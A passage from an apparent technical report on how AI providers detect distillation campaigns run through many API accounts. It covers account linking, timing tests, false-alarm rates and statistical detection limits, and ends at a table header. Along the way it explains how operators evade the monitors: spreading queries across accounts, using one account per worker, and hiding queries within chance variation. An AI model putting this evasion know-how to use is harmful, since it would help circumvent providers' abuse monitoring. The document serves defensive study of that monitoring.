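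Most of the tests also excluded accounts with fewer than ten queries a week. An operator with enough accounts could keep each of them below that level. In the campaign that OpenAI linked to Moonshot, users averaged about four extraction attempts each. Unless they also sent other queries, Khilar's monitor would not have examined their accounts.

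## What do payment, network and timing records add?

When prompts don't reveal which accounts are colluding, a provider can check whether accounts share payment or network records. It can also compare the times of requests. If a single program sends requests through several accounts, their timing may connect them even when they have no other record in common. Both kinds of evidence are most useful when the provider already suspects a few accounts, but neither proves that anyone is training a model on the answers.

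### Joining accounts into groups

A provider can treat its linking records as a graph, with a point for each account and a line between any two accounts that share a record. If accounts A and B paid with the same card, and B and C signed up from the same device, all three belong to one connected group even though A and C share no record. A reviewer can then examine the group as a whole. The provider can also use sign-up patterns, in addition to the payment, address and metadata links that Anthropic used in its February attributions. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a trade-press account of the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, lists similar registration details and frequent switching between models among the patterns the agencies observed.

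A shared payment card is much stronger evidence that accounts are connected than a shared IP address, because strangers rarely use the same card but many can share an IP address. If 5,000 students, each with one account, reach the provider through one university address, linking every pair of accounts would create about 12.5 million links, while a card used by three accounts would create only three.

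If the provider ignored every record that more than 100 accounts share, it would miss a pool of 5,000 fraudulent accounts run from one server. A better rule might require a second link of a different kind, for example that accounts sharing an address also signed up within minutes of each other.

Weak links do the most damage when they form chains that join unrelated accounts into large groups. Suppose 100,000 innocent accounts have accidental links placed at random. At an average of 0.5 links per account, a typical account belongs to a group of about two, but at 1.5, about 58,000 accounts merge into a single group, which is too large to review. Real accidental links cluster in households, offices and universities, so the exact numbers would differ, but adding one more type of weak record to the graph can still make the groups much less useful.

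The absence of links between accounts is weak evidence that they are unrelated, because operators try to remove such links. According to SecureWorld, the agencies found that some operators automatically strip metadata from requests. Alibaba's operators used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which similarly remove links from sign-up and payment records.

### Warning signs in an account's usage

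The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers watch for usage out of proportion to an account's subscription, new accounts that immediately use the maximum, and throughput on the scale of a large company. A provider can check all three without knowing which accounts belong together.

Flat-price subscriptions matter because they often allow more usage than the same money would buy through the API. The agencies say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. SecureWorld reports that StepFun organised its employees' accounts into pools and balanced sessions across them. If a customer on a $200 monthly subscription uses tokens in a month that would cost $6,000 through the API, the ratio of API price to subscription price is 30. The provider can compare that ratio with those of other customers on the same plan.

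A new customer usually tries a few requests, builds something and then increases its usage. A distiller that adds an account to an existing campaign can instead give that account a full share of the work on the first day.

In *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, Paganini (2026) describes further signs from the advisory, including an account that logs in from several IP addresses with different client software, and usage that continues around the clock without the breaks a person would take. Paganini notes that any one sign may mean nothing, and that an organisation with many developers could trigger false alarms.

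Combining signs helps most if innocent accounts rarely show them together. Suppose each of the agencies' three signs appears in 5% of innocent accounts. If the signs were independent, about 12 in every 100,000 innocent accounts would show all three. If they always appeared together, 5,000 would. The true number probably lies between these figures, since a start-up that launches a popular product on a new account could show all three signs in a week.

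All three signs also depend on heavy use, so they would probably miss quiet accounts like those in Moonshot's relay.

### What resellers and cloud platforms hide

The provider has complete linking records only for customers who buy from it directly. If a customer uses the model through a cloud platform, the platform typically handles sign-up and payment. If the customer uses an aggregator, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, the provider may see only the aggregator's account. The agencies warn that some aggregators automatically obscure information about their users.

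A provider may split one campaign into several groups because different companies hold the records. If an operator opens 1,000 accounts with the provider, 1,000 on a cloud platform and 1,000 with a reseller, the provider might find the first thousand but have no record connecting them to the others. It may also make the opposite error and mistake a relay's many customers for one operator. Anthropic has seen proxy networks spread accounts across its own API and outside cloud platforms, so a provider may make both errors in the same investigation.

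The agencies propose that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare activity with each other. SecureWorld notes that competing laboratories have no established way to do this at the scale required, and that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise it or what legal protection participants would have.

### Accounts that act together and accounts that take turns

The provider can still see when each request reaches its servers, even if an intermediary has removed everything else. Research on fake social-media accounts suggests one way to use these times. Khilar's preprint on timing cites *CopyCatch* (2013) and a 2014 system by Cao and colleagues, which look for accounts that act at the same moments, such as forty accounts that all like the same page within a few minutes. *BotMiner* (2008) applies a related idea to hijacked computers by comparing groups that communicate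 alike with groups that behave alike.

These methods might work on accounts like DeepSeek's, whose traffic Anthropic described as synchronised. But when a program divides a queue of prompts among accounts, the accounts often take turns, because a worker waiting for an answer on one account isn't using another.

Khilar's main example has eight workers that share forty keys, one for each account. A dispatcher goes down the list of keys, using the next key for each new request and returning to key 1 after key 40. Each worker waits for its answer before it sends another request, so at most eight keys are busy at once, and they tend to be neighbours on the list. The busy stretch moves along the list as the workers take new keys.

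The provider doesn't know the list or the number of workers, but it can count how many requests are in progress on each account at any moment. If X<sub>i</sub> is the count for account i and N is the total for the group, the occupancy ratio is

R = Var(N) / Σ Var(X<sub>i</sub>)

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a count fluctuates over time. For independent accounts, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, so R is 1. When accounts take turns, one becomes busy as another falls idle. The total then stays steadier than the separate counts would suggest, and R is below 1.

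Suppose each of the eight workers is waiting for an answer 80% of the time, and the dispatcher picks a key at random for each request. The total number of requests in progress averages 6.4, with a variance of 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28. The variances of the forty separate counts add up to about 6.27, so R is about 1.28 / 6.27, or 0.2.

R rises above 1 when accounts are busy at the same moments. This can happen to unrelated accounts on an overloaded server, because every answer slows down at once. In one test, Khilar measured an R of 1.36 for a relay that picked accounts at random. R fell to about 1 when Khilar counted only the starts of requests, which don't depend on how long the answers take. Overload raises R, so it doesn't make unrelated accounts look as if they are taking turns.

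Some dispatchers need a different test. A relay that forwards its customers' requests without waiting for earlier answers has an R of about 1, even if it goes through its accounts in order. But neighboring accounts on its list still tend to be busy at overlapping times, so the provider can use the overlaps to reconstruct the list's order. If each worker instead goes through its own copy of the list, then when an answer ends on one account, a request usually follows on the account listed next.

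Khilar set the thresholds for these tests in simulation and then tried them on a server running one small language model. Given the accounts in each group, the classifier classified all 12 groups correctly under normal conditions and 11 of 12 on an overloaded server. The traffic came from simulated users and campaigns, so the result mainly shows that common types of dispatcher leave different patterns.

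### Counting the workers

Timing can also suggest how many workers are behind a group of accounts. Little's law, a result from the theory of queues, gives

K = λ(D + G)

where K is the number of workers, λ is the number of requests the group sends per second, D is the average time an answer takes and G is the average pause before the worker's next request. If a group sends two requests a second, answers take three seconds and workers pause for one second, there must be 2 × (3 + 1) = 8 workers.

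The provider can measure λ and D directly, but it has to estimate G from the rise above the group's usual request rate shortly after answers end. For ten groups of constantly busy workers, Khilar's estimates were within 0.4 of the true number. Random pauses made the method less accurate and raised one estimate from 8 to 9.1. The method also assumes that workers are always either waiting for an answer or about to send another request, which isn't true of a coding agent that spends several minutes running tests.

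The result could help an investigator judge whether 500 accounts belong to 500 customers or to a program with 20 workers, but it can't identify who runs the program.

### From a few known accounts to the rest

The most successful use of timing starts with accounts that the provider has already linked to a campaign, perhaps through their prompts or a shared payment card. Khilar scores every other account in three ways:

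- whether it is busy when the known accounts are idle
- whether its requests start within a second of the known accounts' answers ending, or the reverse
- whether it is busy at the same time as the known accounts

The method chooses between these scores by hiding each known account in turn and checking which score ranks it highest, so the provider doesn't need to know what kind of dispatcher the campaign uses.

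Khilar measured the rankings by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The main live test used two copies of the model and 742 keys, each limited to 15 requests a minute. The table shows the results after 20 minutes for the case where the provider already knew 20% of the group's accounts.

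| How the dispatcher chooses an account | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random, for a legitimate company's own accounts | 1.00 |
| Two accounts per request, keeping the first answer | 0.98 |
| At random, for a campaign | 0.92–0.95 |
| According to the task's ID | 0.94 |
| Same account until the provider refuses a request | 0.79–0.81 |
| Same account for up to 60 seconds | 0.64–0.74 |
| Next account on a shared list | 0.72 |

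The shared list scores poorly because an account on it overlaps mainly with its neighbours, so a few known accounts provide little information about those further along. In an earlier test, the method did no better than guessing for AI agents that kept one account for each task.

Khilar then used a public record of requests to Chutes, a service that runs many companies' models. The record contains real accounts but no known campaigns, so Khilar added simulated ones, using answer times from the same traffic. In three separate hours with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts, detection AUCs for the four types of group at the top of the table were 0.94 to 1.00 after 20 minutes. Khilar had finalized the code before opening the data for two of those hours.

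Even with a high AUC, many unrelated accounts can rank near the top of the list. At an AUC of 0.94, an average of 6% of unrelated accounts rank above a given campaign account, which would be about 180 out of 3,000, or 6,000 out of 100,000. In an earlier test with 703 keys, Khilar took as many accounts from the top of the ranking as the campaign contained. Of these top-ranked accounts, 72% belonged to the campaign when the dispatcher chose accounts at random, but only 29% did when it chose the least busy account.

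Mistakes in the starting group also make the ranking less accurate. The AUC dropped by 0.05 to 0.15 when half of the accounts in that group were innocent. A provider can use the ranking to decide which accounts to investigate next, but banning everyone near the top would punish many innocent customers.

### Searching without a starting point

If the provider has no suspects, it has to search for timing patterns among all its accounts. This worked for some groups on the test server but failed for the simulated shared list in all three hours of Chutes traffic.

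The difficulty is that unrelated accounts sometimes happen to be busy together. These coincidences average out over time, but a larger service has more of them. Khilar estimates the time needed to find accounts that rotate through a list as

T = κ²Nτ / θ²

where N is the number of accounts, τ measures how long an account's activity stays similar to itself, and θ is the strength of the rotation pattern. The correction κ allows for differences between real accounts. It was 1.9 in simulation but about 3.2 on the Chutes traffic, which means that a search takes about 2.8 times as long.

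The simulated lists had a θ of about 2.7, and τ was about 5.3 seconds. By this formula, finding one account among 3,000 would take about six hours, and finding one among 100,000 would take more than eight days. These are extrapolations from limited data, and each test covered only one account, but they suggest that a blind search is useful mainly against campaigns that keep the same accounts for a long time.

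The search found a real group that appeared to be a relay. Its 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour, almost all to the same model. Random assignment would have given most accounts between about 160 and 215 requests. A dispatcher that goes through a list of accounts in order produces near-equal counts, so these counts support the timing evidence.

Khilar later searched only the busier accounts and found a second apparent relay, made up of 56 accounts with 167 to 175 completed requests each. In another group, 16 accounts each sent exactly 273 requests at the same moments, each account to a different model. This looks like someone comparing models on the same questions. Khilar doesn't claim any of these groups broke the rules, and sharing accounts in this way may be legitimate on an open service like Chutes.

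### Where timing evidence runs out

The legitimate company in Khilar's live tests had four workers that shared a queue of jobs among ten keys. The classifier gave it the same label as a campaign that picked accounts at random, and the ranking method found its remaining accounts even more reliably. If ten such companies were active for every campaign, about ten out of eleven blind alarms would flag a company. The provider can avoid some of these alarms by first combining keys that belong to the same organisation, but this doesn't help with legitimate resellers or teams that share separate accounts.

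Timing tests also fail if each worker always uses its own account. The accounts then show the same pattern as unrelated customers who each run one steady job, so timing can't distinguish them.

How much this kind of evasion slows an operator down depends on the provider's limits. Khilar simulated operators who knew how the detectors worked and chose their dispatcher accordingly. When each account could send only a few requests a minute and the operator could run only eight workers, the best evasion ran at 55% to 61% of the speed of rotating through all the accounts. With looser limits, evasion caused almost no slowdown.

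Timing and prompt monitoring can still make each other harder to avoid. Suppose a per-account monitor becomes more certain as an account sends more queries, with evidence equal to ε√v after v queries. To keep that evidence below a threshold z on every account, an operator who sends n queries needs at least

M = nε² / z²

accounts. With a million queries, ε = 0.1 and z = 3, that is about 1,111 accounts. An operator with only 100 workers would have to move workers between accounts at least 1,011 times, and each move could leave a timing clue. But a single move is weak evidence, and an operator who can afford 1,111 workers at once doesn't have to move any of them.

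### Delaying answers at random

The provider can run an experiment to test whether accounts share workers. In Khilar's version, each answer to a suspected group of accounts has a 50% chance of having its end delayed by 150 milliseconds. If the same worker then sends its next request through another account, that request also tends to arrive later. The provider therefore checks whether requests on the other accounts start later after delayed answers than after undelayed ones.

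Only some of the requests that start on the other accounts in the second after an answer ends come from the worker that was waiting. If that worker sends a third of them, a delay of 150 milliseconds would move the average start by about 50 milliseconds. By Khilar's formula, the provider would need about 700 answers for this shift to reach four standard errors, where one standard error is the typical size of a chance difference. A group that sends two requests a second would produce that many answers in about six minutes.

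To check whether chance could explain the difference, the provider replaces its coin flips with simulated ones and recalculates the difference, perhaps 9,999 times. If only four of the simulated sets produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (9,999 + 1) = 0.0005. Unrelated accounts would produce a result this extreme in at most 0.05% of tests.

This works because unrelated accounts can't respond to the coin flips. A homework deadline or a busy server may make their requests cluster, but these affect delayed and undelayed answers alike. The provider therefore doesn't need a model of normal traffic or a set of clean past weeks, which were both problems for the prompt-based monitors. It must choose the suspected accounts before it starts flipping coins, and use a stricter threshold if it tests many groups.

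In Khilar's tests, groups whose workers changed accounts after every request and didn't add random pauses produced shifts of 12.6 to 17.6 standard errors. In each of two runs, none of the 50 groups of simulated human users had a p-value below 0.01. One relay, which shouldn't have reacted, had a p-value of 0.0015 in the first run, but the effect didn't recur in later runs.

A low error rate in this test means only that the provider seldom links unrelated accounts. The legitimate company's accounts reacted almost as strongly as the campaigns' because those accounts did share workers. Random pauses between requests weakened the effect so much that the test often missed it.

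The delay has little effect on honest users. People who read an answer as it appears won't notice if the last fragment arrives slightly late, though a program that waits for the whole answer will be held up. When Khilar applied the delay to everyone, it added 76 milliseconds on average, and a typical answer on the overloaded server took 1.2% longer. An operator's software could easily detect a pause at the end of an answer, but spreading the delay over the whole answer made individual coin flips hard to detect.

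Khilar also refers to a throttle test from the earlier preprint on query monitoring, in which the provider restricts randomly chosen accounts and checks whether other accounts take over their work. The random choice protects against coincidences, as the coin flips do. Khilar saw takeovers in the live tests, where the server refused requests above an account's normal limit. Campaigns that moved to another account after a refusal usually did so within 0.3 seconds.

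Honest businesses also write software that switches accounts when one key reaches its limit, so that their products keep working. Their accounts would react to a throttle test just as a campaign's would. A customer with only one key has no other account to switch to, so even a brief restriction could interrupt its service.

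## Which innocent users look like a campaign, and how many are flagged?

Students with the same assignment, companies that run one job through several accounts, and researchers who test models can all look like a distillation campaign. Even a detector that wrongly flags only one innocent account in a thousand can flag more innocent accounts than colluding ones, because nearly all accounts are innocent.

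### Innocent groups and the signals they set off

Many methods for finding coordinated accounts assume that genuine users act somewhat independently, so a surprising lack of independence suggests coordination. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) states this assumption. The groups in this table act less independently for ordinary reasons.

| Innocent group | What its accounts share | Signals it can set off |
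|---|---|---|
| A class with one assignment | the same problems in the same week | low topic entropy, similar topic fingerprints |
| A company running one job over several keys | a template and a queue of jobs | near-duplicate prompts, accounts that take turns |
| Researchers running a benchmark | a fixed list of test questions | similar topic fingerprints, equal request counts |
| A customer with permission to create training data | varied prompts aimed at chosen skills | the same content signals as a campaign |
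| People behind one network address | an IP address | links between accounts |

Khilar tested the company and the benchmark runs, but didn't measure how often the other groups would cause an alarm. The signals for those groups follow from how the detectors work.

The 2020 paper suggests combining different kinds of evidence, such as content and timing, to reduce false positives. This protects strangers who share an address but ask about different things. It gives less protection to a class that signs up during a lecture, because those students share an address, a sign-up time and a subject.

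Some customers have the provider's consent to distil its model. For example, a medical software firm with consent might request 200,000 worked diagnoses through ten accounts. An unauthorised distiller might send exactly the same prompts. The only difference is the firm's agreement with the provider, so the provider has to check its contracts as well as its traffic.

### Benchmark runs from several accounts

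In the clearest measurement, Khilar simulated innocent teams that used 3 or 10 accounts to send problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that researchers use to test models. The two-scale test looks for a group of accounts concentrated on an unusual topic. The innocent runs triggered it in 79–80% of the development weeks, about as often as the simulated mathematics campaigns did.

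The hollowed version of the monitor, which looks for accounts that deviate from ordinary traffic in the same direction, treated small teams more gently.

| Benchmark run | Two-scale, development weeks | Two-scale, later weeks | Hollowed, development weeks | Hollowed, later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 accounts | 79–80% | 88% | 42% | 34% |
| 10 accounts | 79–80% | 87% | 97% | 100% |

Runs of MMLU, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects, triggered the two-scale test in only 2–7% of development weeks. These runs, like the broad campaigns that the monitor missed, cover too many subjects to stand out.

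These percentages are the chance of an alarm when a team runs the benchmark. The overall false-alarm rate was only 0.7%, but API customers probably run benchmarks more often than the chatbot users in Khilar's data, so a provider could see many more false alarms.

Khilar ran the suspect groups through a classifier that distinguishes dataset prompts from chat. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught no campaigns, because the accounts whose prompts most resembled a dataset were innocent in every week.

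### The benign-coordination barrier

A monitor that searches for the most coordinated group will find one every week, whether or not there is a campaign. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) reports the same problem with methods for finding influence operations on social media. These methods find dense groups even when accounts act independently or act alike for expected reasons, so a group's density is weak evidence that the method has found a real operation.

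Khilar calls the score that a campaign has to beat the benign-coordination barrier:

B<sub>α</sub> = the (1 − α) quantile of max<sub>G</sub> ψ(G)

ψ(G) is the detector's score for a group G of innocent accounts, the maximum is the highest such score in a week, and α is the permitted false-alarm rate. With α = 1%, the barrier is the score that the highest-scoring innocent group stays below in 99% of weeks.

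In Khilar's test populations of 250 accounts, the suspect group in a typical innocent window scored 1.27, and 99% of innocent windows scored below 3.28. A campaign that scored 3 would be far above the typical innocent score, but the monitor would still miss it.

One innocent group can hide a campaign. Khilar simulated 100 users of an image classifier, 20 of them colluding, and tested for groups whose queries were unusually concentrated. The tests caught every campaign at first, but none after Khilar added a tight cluster of ten innocent accounts to each window. The innocent clusters scored 83 to 159 for concentration, compared with 26 to 30 for the campaigns.

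A second set of tests counted the images the classifier was unsure about, which attackers seek out more than ordinary users do. These tests still caught 79–100% of campaigns with the same innocent cluster present. When Khilar doubled the strength of innocent coordination, the tests caught only 4–12%. A feature that separates campaigns from innocent groups lets a detector tolerate more innocent coordination, but only up to a limit.

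The barrier depends only on innocent traffic, so a provider can estimate it without having seen a campaign. The provider has to keep measuring the barrier, though, because it can change. Khilar compared the strongest shared pattern in real weeks with the strongest pattern after shuffling queries between accounts. A ratio of 1 would mean that users were no more coordinated than expected by chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones, although both came from the same chatbot's logs.

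### When an innocent group matches a campaign exactly

No test can reliably detect a campaign whose queries have exactly the same statistical pattern as an innocent group's, which is also why relays are hard to detect. If such a group appears in a share π of innocent weeks, independently of other traffic, then

detection rate ≤ α / π

Suppose the provider allows alarms in α = 1% of innocent weeks, and π = 20% of innocent weeks contain a matching group. Out of 1,000 innocent weeks, 200 contain a matching group and at most 10 can raise an alarm. Even if all 10 alarms fall in those 200 weeks, the test flags only 5% of them. The test can't distinguish these weeks from weeks with a campaign, so it can flag at most 5% of campaign weeks too.

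A better algorithm can't overcome this limit if it uses the same data. The provider has to accept more false alarms or find a feature that differs between the two groups. A payment record or a university email domain might distinguish them.

The limit applies to one week at a time. If a matching class appears in one week out of five and the campaign runs every week, ten suspicious weeks in a row would be strong evidence that the activity doesn't come from such a class. But a company that tests its product every night could be as persistent as the campaign, and waiting wouldn't help distinguish the two.

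### How many flagged accounts are innocent?

Suppose a provider has one million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to a campaign. Its detector catches 90% of colluding accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. It therefore flags 900 colluding accounts and 999 innocent ones, so a flagged account is slightly more likely to be innocent than colluding.

The result depends heavily on how common colluding accounts are. The table keeps the same detector and changes only their number.

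| Colluding accounts in a million | Colluding accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Colluding share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 24,000 | 21,600 | 976 | 96% |

The last row uses the number of accounts that Anthropic disclosed in February. A provider that measured its detector during such widespread abuse would overestimate how well the detector performs in a month with little abuse.

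### Requests, accounts and weeks

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% can mean very different things depending on its unit. Khilar quotes Anthropic's claim of a rate below 0.1% for its classifiers but doesn't give the unit. The next table assumes that 999,000 innocent accounts each send 33 requests a week and that errors occur independently.

| What the 0.1% refers to | Innocent accounts flagged in a week |
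|---|---|
| Accounts | 999 |
| Requests, if one flagged request is enough | about 32,400 |
| Requests, if an account needs three flagged requests | about 5 |
| Weeks, with one test of all traffic | usually none, with a false alarm about every 19 years |

The figure of 5 is too optimistic because errors aren't independent. If the detector mistakes one of a maths tutor's prompts for distillation, it will probably make the same mistake with the next. A rule that counts flagged requests also affects heavy customers most. A firm that sends 10,000 requests a week would collect about ten false flags even if all its prompts were ordinary.

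A weekly false-alarm rate doesn't measure how many accounts each alarm affects. One version of Khilar's monitor scores up to 20 groups and raised false alarms in 2.5% of innocent windows. Khilar estimates that it would flag about 160 innocent accounts a week in a population of 100,000, or 0.16%.

False alarms also accumulate. If a detector flagged a different 0.1% of innocent accounts every week, about 5% would be flagged at least once in a year, or roughly 50,000 in this example. If it flagged the same 999 accounts each time, far fewer customers would be affected, but they would be flagged every week. With Khilar's weekly test, a quarter of the campaign-free runs on the later data produced at least one alarm within 16 weeks, which is about what we would expect from a weekly rate of 1.8%.

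### Why thresholds go out of date

Khilar set a threshold once, using early weeks, and it raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of 1%. At that rate, a provider would get about six false alarms a year. Later weeks contained more extreme individual users than any of the early weeks, and the general mix of topics had moved away from the original reference.

Shuffling past traffic to create thousands of artificial innocent weeks could save a provider time, but it splits up groups of innocent users who do similar work at the same time. Suppose 30 students work on the same assignment in one week of March. If the provider randomly assigns a year's accounts to 52 artificial weeks, each week gets fewer than one of these students on average. The baseline then no longer includes the class as a group, so the next real class triggers an alarm.

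Khilar measured this effect in simulated traffic with strong trends and clusters. When the baseline was built by drawing accounts independently, the test that looks for groups raised false alarms in 31% of windows, and the test of all traffic together raised them in every window. Drawing whole past windows instead reduced the rate to 0.6%, because each window kept its own classes, trends and company scripts.

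Timing tests have a similar problem. In one hour of the Chutes traffic, 4% of random groups of busy accounts exceeded a threshold that unrelated accounts had almost never reached in synthetic and light traffic, though none did in another hour. Some of the groups above the threshold happened to include members of an apparent relay, so real shared software had raised the background level.

Using whole past weeks requires nearly two years of traffic, because a provider needs about 100 weeks to observe a one-in-a-hundred event even once. The oldest weeks may no longer resemble current use. Even with this method, Khilar advises providers to expect about twice the intended rate.

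### What pooled histories reveal about other users

Comparing queries across accounts can also expose what other customers asked. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated this on a defence against adversarial examples. The defence stores a fingerprint of every image users send and rejects a new image if it closely resembles an earlier one. Anyone with a copy of an image can therefore upload it, and if it is rejected, someone else has probably sent it before.

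In a test on 1,000 images that users had sent and 1,000 that they hadn't, the attack classified every image correctly. Keeping a separate history for each user would prevent the leak, but an attacker could then avoid the defence by using several accounts.

A monitor for distillation could leak information in a similar way. Someone who suspects that a company is using a model to plan a takeover could send likely questions about the deal from several new accounts and watch whether the provider restricts those accounts. A weekly monitor would probably reveal less than the image filter, because it reacts to groups of accounts and only after a delay. Khilar mentions the risk but doesn't measure it.

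The provider can reduce the leak by delaying its response and not revealing which prompts caused an alarm. But a customer who doesn't know the reason for a ban will find it harder to appeal.

Pooling also requires the provider to keep information about innocent customers for longer, because the monitor needs data from past weeks for comparison. The comparison can use stored embeddings instead of the original text, but a person who reviews an alarm will usually need to read at least some of the prompts.

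### What review and appeals can repair

Khilar recommends human review before a provider acts on an alarm. A reviewer can recognise a published benchmark, find a course website or ask a company why its accounts share a template. The reviewer can also check whether a customer has permission to create training data, which a detector can't infer from the prompts.

In the example with 1,000 colluding accounts, the detector flags 1,899 accounts in total. Reviewing them one by one, at 15 minutes each, would take about 475 hours, or a week's work for 12 people. Reviewing whole groups is faster, but staff still have to review every innocent group that the detector flags.

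There is little public evidence on how many groups that would be. Khilar found one group that appeared to rotate requests in each of the three hours of Chutes traffic, but a provider that checks customers' identities would probably see fewer.

Some providers may prefer to slow suspicious accounts down while they investigate, but this still harms innocent customers. Khilar estimates, from the monitor's accuracy in populations of 5,000 to about 7,500 accounts, that each detection would slow down about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts. The throttle test wouldn't reliably clear them, since a simulated innocent team that switched accounts failed it in 82–98% of runs.

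Appeals can restore an account after a mistake, but they can't undo the interruption. A student may lose an evening's work, while a company whose product depends on the API may lose customers. The number of successful appeals also understates the number of mistakes, because some innocent customers will move to another provider instead of appealing. Distillers can appeal too, and one with a convincing shell company may make a better case than a student can.

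Review can also improve later detection. If the provider identifies a benchmarking company and tests its traffic separately, that traffic no longer raises the threshold for flagging other accounts, and less conspicuous campaigns become easier to detect. The provider would still have to monitor the company's accounts, since an operator could seek the same status to hide a campaign.

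## How much can a campaign collect before it is detected?

A longer campaign gives the operator more answers but also gives the provider more evidence. The operator can delay detection by making the campaign resemble ordinary traffic, but ordinary queries seldom teach the student model what the operator wants it to learn. In Khilar's experiments, campaigns that evaded every detector taught a student less than half as much as an undisguised campaign did, though evasion caused no loss for a student that already had the skill.

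### How long the evidence takes to add up

A provider that scores each week's traffic can calculate how many times more likely that score would be with a campaign than without one. The logarithm of this ratio is the week's evidence. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey, the logarithm is negative on average before a change and positive afterwards. A running total therefore tends to fall in ordinary weeks and rise once a campaign has started.

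The average rise per week is called the divergence:

D = E<sub>1</sub>[ln(P<sub>1</sub>(s) / P<sub>0</sub>(s))]

Here P<sub>1</sub>(s) is the probability of a score s in a week with a campaign, P<sub>0</sub>(s) is its probability in an ordinary week, and E<sub>1</sub> is the average over campaign weeks. D is zero only if the two kinds of week have identical scores in the long run. If α is the permitted chance that the whole test ends in a false alarm, the total has to reach about ln(1/α), so the best possible test takes on average about

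ln(1/α) / D weeks

With α = 1%, the provider needs a total of ln 100, or about 4.6. If D = 0.5, a typical campaign week multiplies the odds that the traffic comes from a campaign rather than ordinary use by about 1.65. The provider then needs 4.6 / 0.5 = 9.2 weeks. The table shows other values of D for a campaign that sends 1,640 queries a week, as Khilar's did.

| D per week | Weeks to detection | Queries sent by then |
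|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 3,800 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 15,100 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 75,500 |
| 0.01 | 461 | 755,000 |

A small but lasting difference is therefore detected eventually, but a delay of 461 weeks is hardly better in practice than no detection.

The formula also assumes that the provider starts counting when the campaign starts. If the campaign could begin at any time, the provider has more opportunities for a false alarm and needs more evidence. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves that the minimum delay then grows with the logarithm of the monitoring period. For a year of weekly scores, ln 52 is about 4.0. A detector that waited for a total of 4.6 + 4.0 = 8.6 would take about 17 weeks in the example instead of nine.

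An operator who knows the provider's tolerance for false alarms can collect even more before being detected. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the same theory to errors in a language model's text, explains that a detector needs ln γ units of evidence to keep false alarms γ observations apart on average. If the change has a fixed size, making false alarms a hundred times rarer, from one in 100 weeks to one in 10,000, only doubles the detection delay. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) studies an adversary who makes a smaller change when the detector is set to allow fewer false alarms. The delay can then grow in proportion to γ, so a genuine alarm takes about as long to arrive as a false one.

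Ramtin and colleagues measure damage as the detection delay multiplied by a quantity that increases with the divergence, so a longer delay doesn't necessarily mean more harm. A distiller faces the same trade-off, because a campaign that is harder to detect usually collects fewer useful answers each week.

### The square-root law

In Khilar's chat logs, where 1.48% of queries concerned useful mathematics, twelve weeks of 1,640 ordinary queries (19,680 in total) would include about 291 useful ones. If users choose their topics independently, this number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 17. An operator can hide some extra useful queries in that variation:

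m = √(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α))

where m is the number of extra queries, p is the useful share of ordinary traffic and n is the total number of queries. With p = 0.0148, n = 19,680 and α = 1%, m is about 51, or three standard deviations. The campaign could therefore collect about 342 useful answers in twelve weeks, compared with the 291 that ordinary users would have received anyway.

Chance variation grows with the square root of the number of queries, so a campaign four times as long can hide only twice as many extra queries. Over 48 weeks, the operator could add about 103 useful queries to an expected 1,165. Researchers first found this pattern in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary files. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example of a file four times as large, which can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk of detection.

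*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves a similar law for radio signals hidden in noise. A sender who uses a channel n times can hide a message of length proportional to √n. If the sender tries to send a much longer one, either an eavesdropper will almost certainly notice or the receiver can't decode it reliably.

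The allowance depends on how well the observer can predict ordinary traffic. Ahmadi and Deppe (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, consider an eavesdropper who subtracts every signal it can predict, so that only the remaining noise can hide a message. A provider could similarly account for exam season before it looks for extra mathematics queries. But it can't predict every homework deadline or news story, so real traffic varies more than independent queries would, and the real allowance is probably larger than 51.

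### Not knowing which accounts to watch

The figure of 51 also assumes that the provider already knows which accounts to watch, which makes detection much easier. Suppose half of a campaign's queries are useful, compared with 1.48% of ordinary ones. By the same theory, an ideal monitor given the accounts would need only about four queries to detect the campaign. Khilar's monitor had to find the accounts first, and it caught such a campaign in at most 4% of tests. That campaign sent about 820 useful queries a week, whereas the square-root law would have allowed it about four extra ones.

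Khilar also calculates the allowance for a monitor that can recognise accounts devoted to mathematics but can't tell which of them are colluding. Only 0.25% of ordinary accounts were devoted to mathematics, or about 250 in a population of 100,000. About 14 colluding accounts could hide among those 250 for twelve weeks. If each sent 33 queries a week and half the answers were useful, they would collect about 2,800 useful answers, more than fifty times the extra amount that the square-root law allows.

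The number of colluding accounts that can go undetected grows with the square root of the total number of accounts, so about ten times as many could hide on a service with 100 times as many customers. The number would be larger for a popular skill such as programming, because the provider would have to rule out more innocent customers with the same interest.

### What a student learns from a hidden campaign

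To measure what operators give up to avoid detection, Khilar assembled the question-answer pairs that each simulated campaign would have collected. The answers came from the original datasets or from replies in the chat logs. Khilar then fine-tuned a small student model on the pairs and tested it on 400 GSM8K problems.

The main student was SmolLM2-360M, the 360-million-parameter model that lacked the skill at first. The table shows its improvement after campaigns of 3,000 queries, averaged over two training runs.

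| Campaign | Gain in percentage points | Extra problems solved | Caught by the hollowed monitor |
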